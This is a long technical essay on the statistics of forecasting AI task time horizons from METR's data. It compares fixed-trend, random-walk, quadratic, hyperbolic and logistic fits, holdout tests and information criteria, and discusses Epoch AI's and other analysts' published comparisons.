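Kwa and colleagues separately measured how much the first two sources of uncertainty, and ten combinations of weighting and other fitting choices, moved the date at which AI reaches a one-month horizon. Tasks and runs contributed most. All the sources combined gave an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on late 2029. They said most of their real uncertainty was about whether the growth rate would change and whether the results apply to real work.

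The bootstrap also doesn't detect a mistake in the method, because every resample repeats it. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting code contained a penalty that made the success curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but the doubling time barely changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days (interval 104 to 158) in the current fit, against 131 days (107 to 161) in January. METR had also added models in the meantime, so the two-day difference isn't due to the correction alone.

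### Two models of the noise

An interval for a future horizon is different from an interval for the slope, and it depends on whether the frontier returns to its trend after a surprise. For example, if a new training method puts the frontier one doubling above its trend, the frontier could drift back to the old line or carry on from the higher level.

With a fixed trend, it goes back. Each observation is y = a + bt + e, and the miss e has no effect on the next one. With a random walk with drift, it carries on:

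yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average growth per period (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock. Every shock is permanent, so today's level is the starting point for all later growth.

SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models* derives the standard 95% forecast intervals for models whose constants are known exactly. Around a fixed trend, the interval is ±1.96σ at any distance, where σ is the typical size of the error, while for a random walk it is ±1.96σ√h at a distance of h periods. In practice we have to estimate the growth rate, and an error in that estimate causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the distance. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the variance of the forecast error then grows with the square of the distance in both models.

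For the fixed trend, the variance at a future date x₀ is

s² × (1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

The three terms come from the future model's own scatter, uncertainty about the line's height, and uncertainty about its slope. *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* (Clements and Hendry, 2000) gives the approximation s²(1 + 4/n + 12h/n² + 12h²/n³) for n evenly spaced observations.

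For the random walk, the variance is

K² × (h + h²/T)

where K² is the variance of the shocks per year, h is the distance in years and T is the number of years the data span. The first term is the shocks still to come and the second is the error in the drift.

For the six models, the random walk's estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. It is (8.32 − 1.81)/986 doublings per day, or one doubling every 151 days. The models in between affect only K. For each of the five gaps between releases, the squared difference between the actual and expected rise is divided by the length of the gap in years. The sum of the five results divided by four is K² = 1.89, so K is 1.38 doublings. The data span 2.70 years. Both statistical models leave four degrees of freedom, so both intervals extend 2.78 standard errors each way.

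| Forecast from 24 November 2025 | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead: central forecast | 33 hours | 28 hours |
| Standard error | 0.91 doublings | 1.61 doublings |
| 95% interval | 5.6 to 189 hours | 1.3 to 630 hours |
| Three years ahead: central forecast | 1,310 hours | 800 hours |
| Standard error | 1.33 doublings | 3.46 doublings |
| 95% interval | 100 to 17,000 hours | 1 to 630,000 hours |

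The one-year date has just passed. Faisal's second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, falls inside both intervals. This is a very weak test because the intervals are so wide and the figure is based on a different set of tasks.

Three years ahead, the random walk gives a range from one hour, well below the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, to about 300 working years. This range is useless as a forecast, and it is wider than it should be because the calculation treats every measurement error as a permanent shock. METR's error on one horizon is about half a doubling, so the measured horizons of two equally capable models could easily differ by 0.7 doublings. That could explain much of o3's apparent gain of one doubling over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 51 days. If K were half as large, the three-year interval would run from 29 hours to about 22,000 hours.

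The fixed trend errs in the other direction because it rules out permanent shocks, such as a new training method whose gains carry over to later releases. The frontier is probably closer to a random walk that METR observes with error, so a sensible interval lies somewhere between the two columns.

The wrong model can greatly understate or overstate the uncertainty of a growth rate. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 periods that grew by 2.5% per period. When the data followed a random walk, fitting a line gave a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51 points, twelve times as much. The random-walk model overstated the uncertainty when the data followed a fixed trend, giving a standard error of 0.71 points instead of 0.07.

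Diebold and Kilian found in *Unit root tests are useful for selecting forecasting models* (1999) that testing for a random walk before choosing a forecasting model improves forecasts. But those tests need long series, and METR's trend rests on about a dozen AI models. Experience with economic data favours the random walk. For example, *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared forecasts for 14 annual US series, and forecasts that treated shocks as permanent were regularly more accurate at both short and long horizons.

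### How errors grew for other technologies

The best evidence closer to AI comes from technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes up to that year and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

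Farmer and Lafond used the random walk with drift. Its expected squared error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m), where m is the number of yearly changes used in the estimate. This is the formula above with T = m. With m = 5, the expected squared error is 1.2K² after one year, 4.8K² after three and 30K² after ten, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. The errors should be even larger because K is also estimated from five changes, and they corrected for this. They divided each error by the technology's volatility, which let them pool errors across technologies as different as milk and memory chips.

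The squared errors grew with forecast distance almost exactly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to correlation between successive shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Their extended model adds a share θ of last year's shock to this year's change, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 distances. Averaging the estimates from the individual series gave 0.25, which they rejected because it predicted errors that were too small. At long distances and with plenty of data, θ = 0.63 multiplies the error variance by about 1.9, which makes the interval nearly 40% wider.

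Their forecast for solar panels, for example, used 33 yearly price changes, a much longer series than any in AI. Although the price had fallen by about 10% a year, they still put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. The cost of DNA sequencing, which improved fastest in the set, halved roughly every ten months, with yearly shocks of about 1.2 doublings. Time horizons grow about twice as fast, so the six-model estimate of 1.38 for their shocks is not implausible, even though measurement error inflates it.

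These results may not carry over fully to AI, because costs in dollars have a more stable meaning than horizons on a changing task suite. Farmer and Lafond also chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete series. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse. However, when Farmer and Lafond removed half the technologies at random, errors grew in much the same way.

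Replacing calendar time with a measure of effort doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared trends in time with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

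### Where to start the fit

The starting date can change the result more than any refinement of the statistics. The same six models give these doubling times, with ordinary least-squares intervals:

| First model in the fit | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6 | 137 days | 106 to 192 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 5 | 112 days | 95 to 137 days |
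| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 120 days | 66 to 687 days |
| o3 | 3 | 158 days | 74 days to no growth at all |

An analyst can make progress look rapid by starting the fit in November 2023, or make it appear to slow down by starting with o3. The November 2023 fit has the narrowest interval, and its R-squared is 0.99 instead of 0.96, because dropping the first GPT-4 removes a point that lies off the trend. An interval is valid only if the analyst chose the window without looking at the result. Otherwise, as these fits show, it is easy to get a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

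Starting the fit later makes sense if the growth rate has changed, because older data then come from a process that has ended. But a shorter window makes the slope estimate less precise. With evenly spaced models and a fixed trend, the standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to the window length to the power 1.5, so halving the window makes the error 2.8 times as large. For a random walk the factor is only 1.4, but the error is larger to begin with.

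METR faced this trade-off early on. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. They decided that neither estimate was a sound basis for a forecast, so they wrote a set of very short tasks, some taking people only a second or two, to measure models back to GPT-2. The longer series gave a doubling time of 212 days. Without the short tasks, models from 2023 to 2025 gave 191 days, so the long and short windows nearly agreed on the data available then.

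On suite 1.1, the estimated doubling time shortens as the start year of the fit moves later. It is 196 days starting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, though METR publishes no interval for the last figure. *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses a doubling time of four months for 2024–25 and three months for 2025 alone.

These differences matter because errors in the slope compound. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a one-month horizon was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving every horizon estimate would add only 0.6 years to that forecast, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

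Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window that enough of their series allowed. Some technologies changed course, but not often or sharply enough to make old data harmful on average. A long window is therefore a reasonable default for AI too, though an average over 53 technologies can't rule out a break in one of them. Until a formal test settles whether the growth rate of time horizons has changed, a forecast should use at least two starting dates fixed in advance and report the gap between the results as part of its uncertainty. METR's estimated doubling time is 196 days using data since 2019 and 131 days using data since 2023, and the gap between them is wider than METR's published interval around either estimate.

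## Comparing exponential with faster-than-exponential curves

Instead of choosing a starting date, an analyst can keep all the data and fit a curve whose growth rate rises. The simplest one adds a squared term to the log-linear trend:

log₂ h = a + bt + ct²

If c is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the fitted c is positive, and the sum of squared residuals falls from 1.74 to 1.00. For 24 November 2026, a year after Claude Opus 4.5, this quadratic predicts a time horizon of 206 hours, while the straight line predicts 33.

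An extra constant can never make the fit worse, so the closer fit is not a reason to believe the 206-hour figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, rejects more flexible curves for this reason. With only 12 frontier models, the extra constants would probably fit noise.

Faster-than-exponential curves also differ in whether they reach infinity on a fixed date, which forecasters call a singularity. A hyperbola does, but the quadratic gives a finite horizon on every date, even though its growth rate keeps rising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% as an example of faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't imply a singularity.

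### AIC and BIC

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) reward a close fit and charge for each constant. For a least-squares fit to n points, with RSS the sum of squared residuals and k the number of estimated constants (including the size of the typical error), they are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

A lower score is better on both AIC and BIC. AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new data from the same process. BIC approximates which curve is most probable, assuming all the curves were equally probable before seeing the data. With eight or more data points, BIC penalizes each additional constant more heavily than AIC does.

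For the six models, the quadratic improves the first term by 3.31. The penalty for the extra constant is 2 in AIC and ln 6, or 1.79, in BIC, so the quadratic scores better on both. If the AIC values differ by Δ, the worse curve has e^(−Δ/2) times the support of the better one. Here Δ is 1.31, which gives the quadratic an Akaike weight of 0.66 and the line 0.34.

Plain AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when data are scarce. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the score, which with six models is 12 for the line and 40 for the quadratic. The correction turns a 1-point lead for the quadratic into a 27-point lead for the line.

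Treating each day as a data point causes the opposite problem. A 5% reduction in the squared residuals counts for 0.3 points with six observations and 26 points with 500, so a daily series of the best score to date will seem to support almost any extra bend in the curve.

### Holdout tests

In a holdout test, the analyst fits each curve to the earlier data and scores its predictions on the later data. In the expanding-window version, the analyst fits the curves to a few early points, forecasts what follows, adds the next point and repeats. An extra parameter improves a curve's score only if it improves the forecasts.

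Here is the test on the same six models, starting with the first four:

| Fitted to | Model to predict | Actual, minutes | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four models | GPT-5 | 214 | 151 | 443 |
| First four models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 255 | 2,050 |
| First five models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 303 | 872 |

The line is off by at most about half a doubling, while the quadratic is too high by 1.1 to 2.7 doublings. The quadratic treats the jump after the two GPT-4 versions as an acceleration and extrapolates it.

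Three forecasts, two of them for the same model, are very little evidence. A holdout test also can't show whether a curve predicts changes that come after the data end. But it does measure how well a curve forecasts. A test that drops points at random does not, because filling a gap between two known models is much easier than predicting the next one.

### Minutes or log-minutes

The unit in which an analyst measures the errors can decide which curve wins. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have horizons of 4, 30 and 400 minutes. The table scores three fitted curves by their squared errors, in minutes and in doublings:

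| Curve | Fitted values, minutes | Squared error, minutes | Squared error, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, fitted to the logarithms | 3.6, 36, 363 | 1,378 | 0.11 |
| Hyperbola, fitted to the minutes | 13, 25, 400 | 104 | 2.9 |
| Exponential, fitted to the minutes | 2.3, 30, 400 | 3 | 0.65 |

In the top two rows, the hyperbola fits much better when errors are measured in minutes, but the exponential fits much better when they are measured in doublings. The hyperbola puts the first model at three times its true horizon, which is an error of only nine minutes. The exponential is 9% too low on the last model, which is an error of 37 minutes. The comparison in minutes is also unfair, because only the hyperbola was fitted to minimize errors in minutes. An exponential fitted the same way (bottom row) has smaller errors in minutes than the hyperbola.

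In August 2025, shortly after METR measured GPT-5, this mistake produced a forecast of an imminent singularity. A LessWrong contributor fitted the curve H = C/(t_s − t)^q, in which the horizon H becomes infinite at date t_s. The hyperbolas had much smaller errors than the exponential. The singularity date was 6 November 2025 with q = 1, 6 May 2026 with q = 2, and 15 November 2026 with q = 3.

Another contributor read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the raw scale. With q = 2, the hyperbola had a total error of 0.209, against 1.29 for the exponential. Refitting the exponential to the raw horizons cut its error to 0.107, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit clearly better when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The original poster agreed and corrected the post.

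The original results already suggested an exponential. The fit kept improving as q rose to 40, and this family of curves approaches an exponential as q grows and the singularity moves further away. All three dates have now passed without the horizon becoming infinite.

Logarithms remain the better default for time horizons. Whatever the unit, every curve must be fitted and scored in the same one.

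### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough holdout comparison so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April. It covers four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, on suite 1.1;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming on unusual problems.

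Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. Because the horizons are already in logarithms, an "exponential" here means that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

| Curve | Formula for the score y | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a date; BIC chooses | 2 or 4 |
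| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | 4 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

Reasoning models are systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering; OpenAI's o1 was an early example.

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. The first version included only models that set a new best score on release, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third listed the best score to date for every day. The fourth used straight lines between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

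The expanding windows started with at least four or five points per curve. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured the typical forecast error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as the main score in advance, which removed one opportunity to pick a favourable result.

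On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single line forecast best. That test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may explain why recent training methods have helped less there. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the comparison could easily have missed a real acceleration.

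Epoch AI tested the rankings by dropping single models, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data, and ranking the curves again. It counted a curve as a close alternative if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met that threshold on each of the three measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

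This is good evidence that a single line since 2023 is too simple for those three measures, but much weaker evidence for continuing acceleration. Two lines imply that growth has moved to a faster but constant rate, while a quadratic or a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up.

The reasoning split also relies on hindsight, because reasoning models did not yet exist in January 2024. Successive six-month windows overlap, so one unusual release affects several scores. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training.

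### Horizons measured against people

The preferred curve can change with the measure of capability. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks at which an AI is at least as reliable as people. People also fail at long tasks, so METR's fixed 50% success target may be higher than any human could reach on them.

This horizon is the task length at which the success curve fitted to an AI crosses the one fitted to METR's human participants. GPT-5's success rate falls to 50% at 137 minutes, and the human rate does so at 98 minutes. The human curve falls more slowly, so the two cross at about 4.5 hours. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

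The author then compared an exponential with a three-constant hyperbola, using AIC with the small-sample correction. For the 50% horizon, the two were nearly tied, with Akaike weights of 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the human-relative horizon, the hyperbola's weight was 0.99. The author excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3 as poor-quality data and warned that the weights were sensitive to such choices.

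There is a mathematical reason to expect a singularity here. Let b be the steepness of the AI's curve, h its 50% horizon, and b_H and h_H the same quantities for people. The curves cross at

log₂ t = (b log₂ h − b_H log₂ h_H) / (b − b_H)

As b approaches b_H, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. Claude Opus 4.5 had a steepness of 0.40, close to the 0.38 for people, so its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. At that task length, both curves give a success rate of about one in 200,000.

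This number is almost entirely extrapolation, as the author recognized. With the rounded values, raising the AI's steepness from 0.40 to 0.41 cuts the horizon from about 240 billion minutes to 260 million.

The human data are a bigger problem. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks that paid better. If people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% that the fitted curve gives, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 840,000 years. Because a plausible correction changes the measure this much, it can't be used to determine the shape of AI progress.

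A critic in the comments also disputed the claim that AI success curves are steadily approaching the human slope, because the critic had found no consistent trend in OpenAI's models. The author replied that OpenAI's trend was statistically significant, but conceded that the trend across all companies became significant only with Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing AI with people is sound, but it requires people who have good reason to finish the long tasks.

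### Four paths through the same data

METR fits its trend as if the estimated horizons were exact. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes this step while arguing for an alternative to METR's exponential. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) instead estimated task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each constant, called a prior, and updates them with the data.

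It also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Moss tried four paths for ability over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating, the last of which levels off. The data were METR's suite 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.067 for every path. Scores for predicting left-out results were also close. The dates for reaching a given 50% horizon were not:

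| Path | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |

The saturating path almost never reaches either milestone. The gap between the linear and quadratic paths grows from ten months at the one-month horizon to 31 months at the 125-year horizon. Each interval is valid only if its path is right, so no single row shows the full uncertainty. Moss adds that even these intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as known exactly.

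When Moss fitted a curve with a singularity, the estimated date barely moved from its prior. A singularity date from such a fit therefore mostly reflects the assumed prior.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the four paths still scored about equally, but all fit poorly around a visible kink before the newer models.

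The scores are close partly because of how the test works. Moss's model lets each AI be better or worse than the trend for its date, so when one result is left out, that AI's results on other tasks largely determine the prediction, whichever trend curve the analyst chose. Leaving out every AI from the last six months, as Epoch AI does, would be a stricter test of the trend's shape.

### Must horizons eventually outgrow an exponential?

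When forecasters can't tell from the data which curve is right, they rely on theoretical arguments, the best known of which is in METR's paper. If a future AI can complete every task that human experts can, of any length, with at least 50% success, its 50% horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially on the way.

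The argument is valid, but *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that it assumes AI will reach an infinite time horizon. Someone who trusts the exponential could equally conclude that the current path doesn't lead to such an AI. A superintelligent system could also have a horizon of a million years, which is still finite.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives a reason why an AI's time horizon might stay finite. If an AI has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error in each hour's worth of human work, its chance of finishing a t-hour task is 0.99^t, which gives a 50% horizon of 69 hours. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the horizon to 693 hours. The horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate is zero. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon follows an ordinary exponential.

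This model is too simple, since it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio is nearer a fifth. But it shows that an AI could keep improving indefinitely while its horizon grows only exponentially.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, makes a better argument for acceleration. People handle a long project by dividing it into stages, tracking progress and learning as they go. An AI that had mastered these general skills might need few new ones to move from one-year tasks to much longer ones, in which case each doubling of task length would be easier than the last.

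Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. If d is below 1, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − d) months, so with d = 0.92 the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. If d is 1, growth is exponential and the horizon stays finite. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the default date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

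If it gets progressively easier to extend AI to longer tasks, the curve relating a task's human completion time to its difficulty for AI should flatten at the long end. But Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch at the short end, and Moss found little curvature anywhere. This is evidence that the effect hasn't started within the range of METR's task suite, though the curve could still flatten for tasks that take people a month or a year.

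Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that 50% time horizons are already well into superexponential growth. But commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noted that Claude Opus 4.6 rose well above the old trend at 50% success while staying close to a straight line at 80%. Noise near the top of the task suite could explain the difference.

A faster exponential also explains much of the rise. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is roughly twice that. But an exponential that starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles every 131 days, METR's rate for models since 2023, reaches 37 hours after a year. The quadratic's prediction of 206 hours was far too high, although the change of task suite makes this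 a rough check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) tested the forecasts against OpenAI's internal data on real work. After Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, AI handled tasks of about 16 minutes at 80% success. The original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high. Part of this gap is a difference in level, because specialists work much faster than METR's contractors and real tasks are messier. The growth rate is more relevant here, and from June to October the time horizon in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The data cover only five months at one company, but they don't support a steepening curve.

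Better measurements of long tasks could eventually distinguish the two curves. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, the path with d = 0.92 reaches a working month after 17 months and the exponential after 20. The curves then differ by only about 0.7 doublings, not much more than METR's usual error on a single model. Five doublings later, at about 5,500 hours, they reach the same horizon nearly a year apart. To tell the curves apart from horizons alone, evaluators will probably need tasks that take people well over a month.

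## Fitting curves that level off

A logistic curve has one more constant than an exponential, which is its ceiling. Anyone who expects AI progress to level off will care most about the ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about it.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The logarithm of a logistic curve with ceiling K, early growth rate r and inflection date m is

ln y = (ln K − rm) + rt − ln(1 + e^(r(t − m)))

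Well before the inflection, the last term is close to zero, leaving a straight line with slope r and intercept ln K − rm. Early data determine that intercept but not K and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later doesn't change the line. If time horizons double every 131 days, early data fit a ceiling of 10 hours just as well as a ceiling of 10,000 hours with an inflection 3.6 years later.

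Only the last term contains information about the ceiling. It measures how far the curve has fallen below its original exponential. At a fraction f of the ceiling, the shortfall is −log₂(1 − f) doublings, which is 0.15 doublings at 10% of the ceiling, 0.5 at 29% and 1 at the inflection point. METR's error on a single model is about half a doubling, so one measurement isn't enough to detect the bend until the curve reaches roughly 30% of the ceiling.

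The problem is worse because the early growth rate is also unknown, and a slightly faster start can hide the beginning of the bend. Here are two logistic curves for a time horizon. Curve A has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, an early doubling time of 3.8 months and an inflection in month 29. Curve B has a ceiling of 100,000 minutes, an early doubling time of 4 months and an inflection in month 57.

| Month | Curve A, minutes | Curve B, minutes |
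|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| 16 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| 20 | 157 | 160 |
| 24 | 279 | 319 |
| 36 | 775 | 2,496 |
| 60 | 996 | 62,098 |

The curves differ by at most 4% in the first 20 months, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. No time-horizon measurement is nearly precise enough to detect a 4% difference. By month 60, curve B is 62 times as high as curve A.

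The classic study of this problem is *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Debecker and Modis. They fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the error on each point and the length of the history, and tabulated the uncertainty in the curve's three constants. Their rule of thumb for this uncertainty applies only if the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and the error on each point is below 10%.

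A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. When a curve is at a fraction f of its ceiling, raising the ceiling by 1% raises the curve by only f%. Suppose eight models come out one early doubling time apart, with independent errors of a known typical size. The 95% interval for the ceiling then extends by about these factors in each direction:

| Newest model's position | Typical error of 10% | Typical error of half a doubling |
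|---|---|---|
| 20% of the ceiling | 5.8 | 600 |
| 50% of the ceiling | 1.8 | 8 |
| 80% of the ceiling | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The factor of 600 effectively means no upper limit. With errors as large as METR's, the ceiling would be uncertain by a factor of eight in either direction even if the frontier had already reached its inflection point.

### Ceilings known in advance

A test scored in percent can't go above 100%, so the ceiling K of a logistic curve fitted to its scores doesn't need to be estimated. With K fixed, ln(y/(K − y)), where y is the score, is a straight line in time, and even early data can determine its slope and intercept.

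Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* uses this ceiling to criticise four charts on which Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, drew exponential curves through benchmark scores. One showed scores on GDPval, which compares AI with human experts on professional tasks. Its curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a science test where scores had risen from about 12% to 94%, the latest eight models all fell below the exponential curve.

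Splained is right to criticize the curves, but it is wrong to treat their S-shape as evidence against continuing exponential improvement in AI. Under the ECI formula, steady progress, which goes with exponentially growing time horizons, also produces an S-shaped curve on a percentage test, because scores level off as they approach the test's maximum.

### A plateau fitted to METR's horizons

Time horizons have no ceiling known in advance, so an analyst has to estimate one. The best-known attempt is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania released on 9 February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original-suite horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by minimising the squared errors in minutes. The curve's estimated inflection date was 6 June 2025, eight months before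 the paper's release.

They also fitted a model with two components, base capability b and reasoning r:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here h is the horizon, and r counts only for reasoning models. In the main version, b and r each follow a logistic curve in release date. Ge and colleagues argue that base models improved exponentially as they grew larger and trained on more data, then improved more slowly as scaling became too expensive, while reasoning became the source of growth. The fitted inflection for the base component was 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The inflection for reasoning was 6 June 2026, so they expected overall progress to level off soon afterwards unless there was another breakthrough.

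They scored each curve by its mean squared error, in minutes squared, on the same models they had used to fit it:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, logistic components | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, spline components | 512 |
| Base × reasoning, exponential components | 2,875 |

The typical error is about 5 minutes for the single logistic and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, so scoring it in minutes puts it at a disadvantage, as with the hyperbolas of August 2025. Refitting an exponential in minutes to the same 15 horizons lowers its mean squared error to about 71, which is a typical error of about 8 minutes. That closes most of the gap, though the logistic, which has an extra constant, still fits better.

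Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more constants than METR's, and that they did not test on held-out data. They call continued exponential growth plausible and write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", but only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The later version, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract keeps the disclaimer and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

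### What later models did to the fit

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, which for this curve is 6 June 2025. On the original suite, METR (2026) put o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, from July 2025, at 109, so the ceiling should be roughly 190 to 220 minutes. A refit with the inflection held at that date gives a best ceiling of 214 minutes, or about 3.6 hours, using the horizons and release dates listed in *AI Doubling Rate*, an online course page. The mean squared error of the refit is 31, close to the published 27.

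| Model | Horizon, minutes | 95% interval, minutes | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, suite 1.1 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, suite 1.1 | 719 | 300 to 3,960 | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), suite 1.1 | at least 960 | 510 to 3,300 | at least 4.5 |

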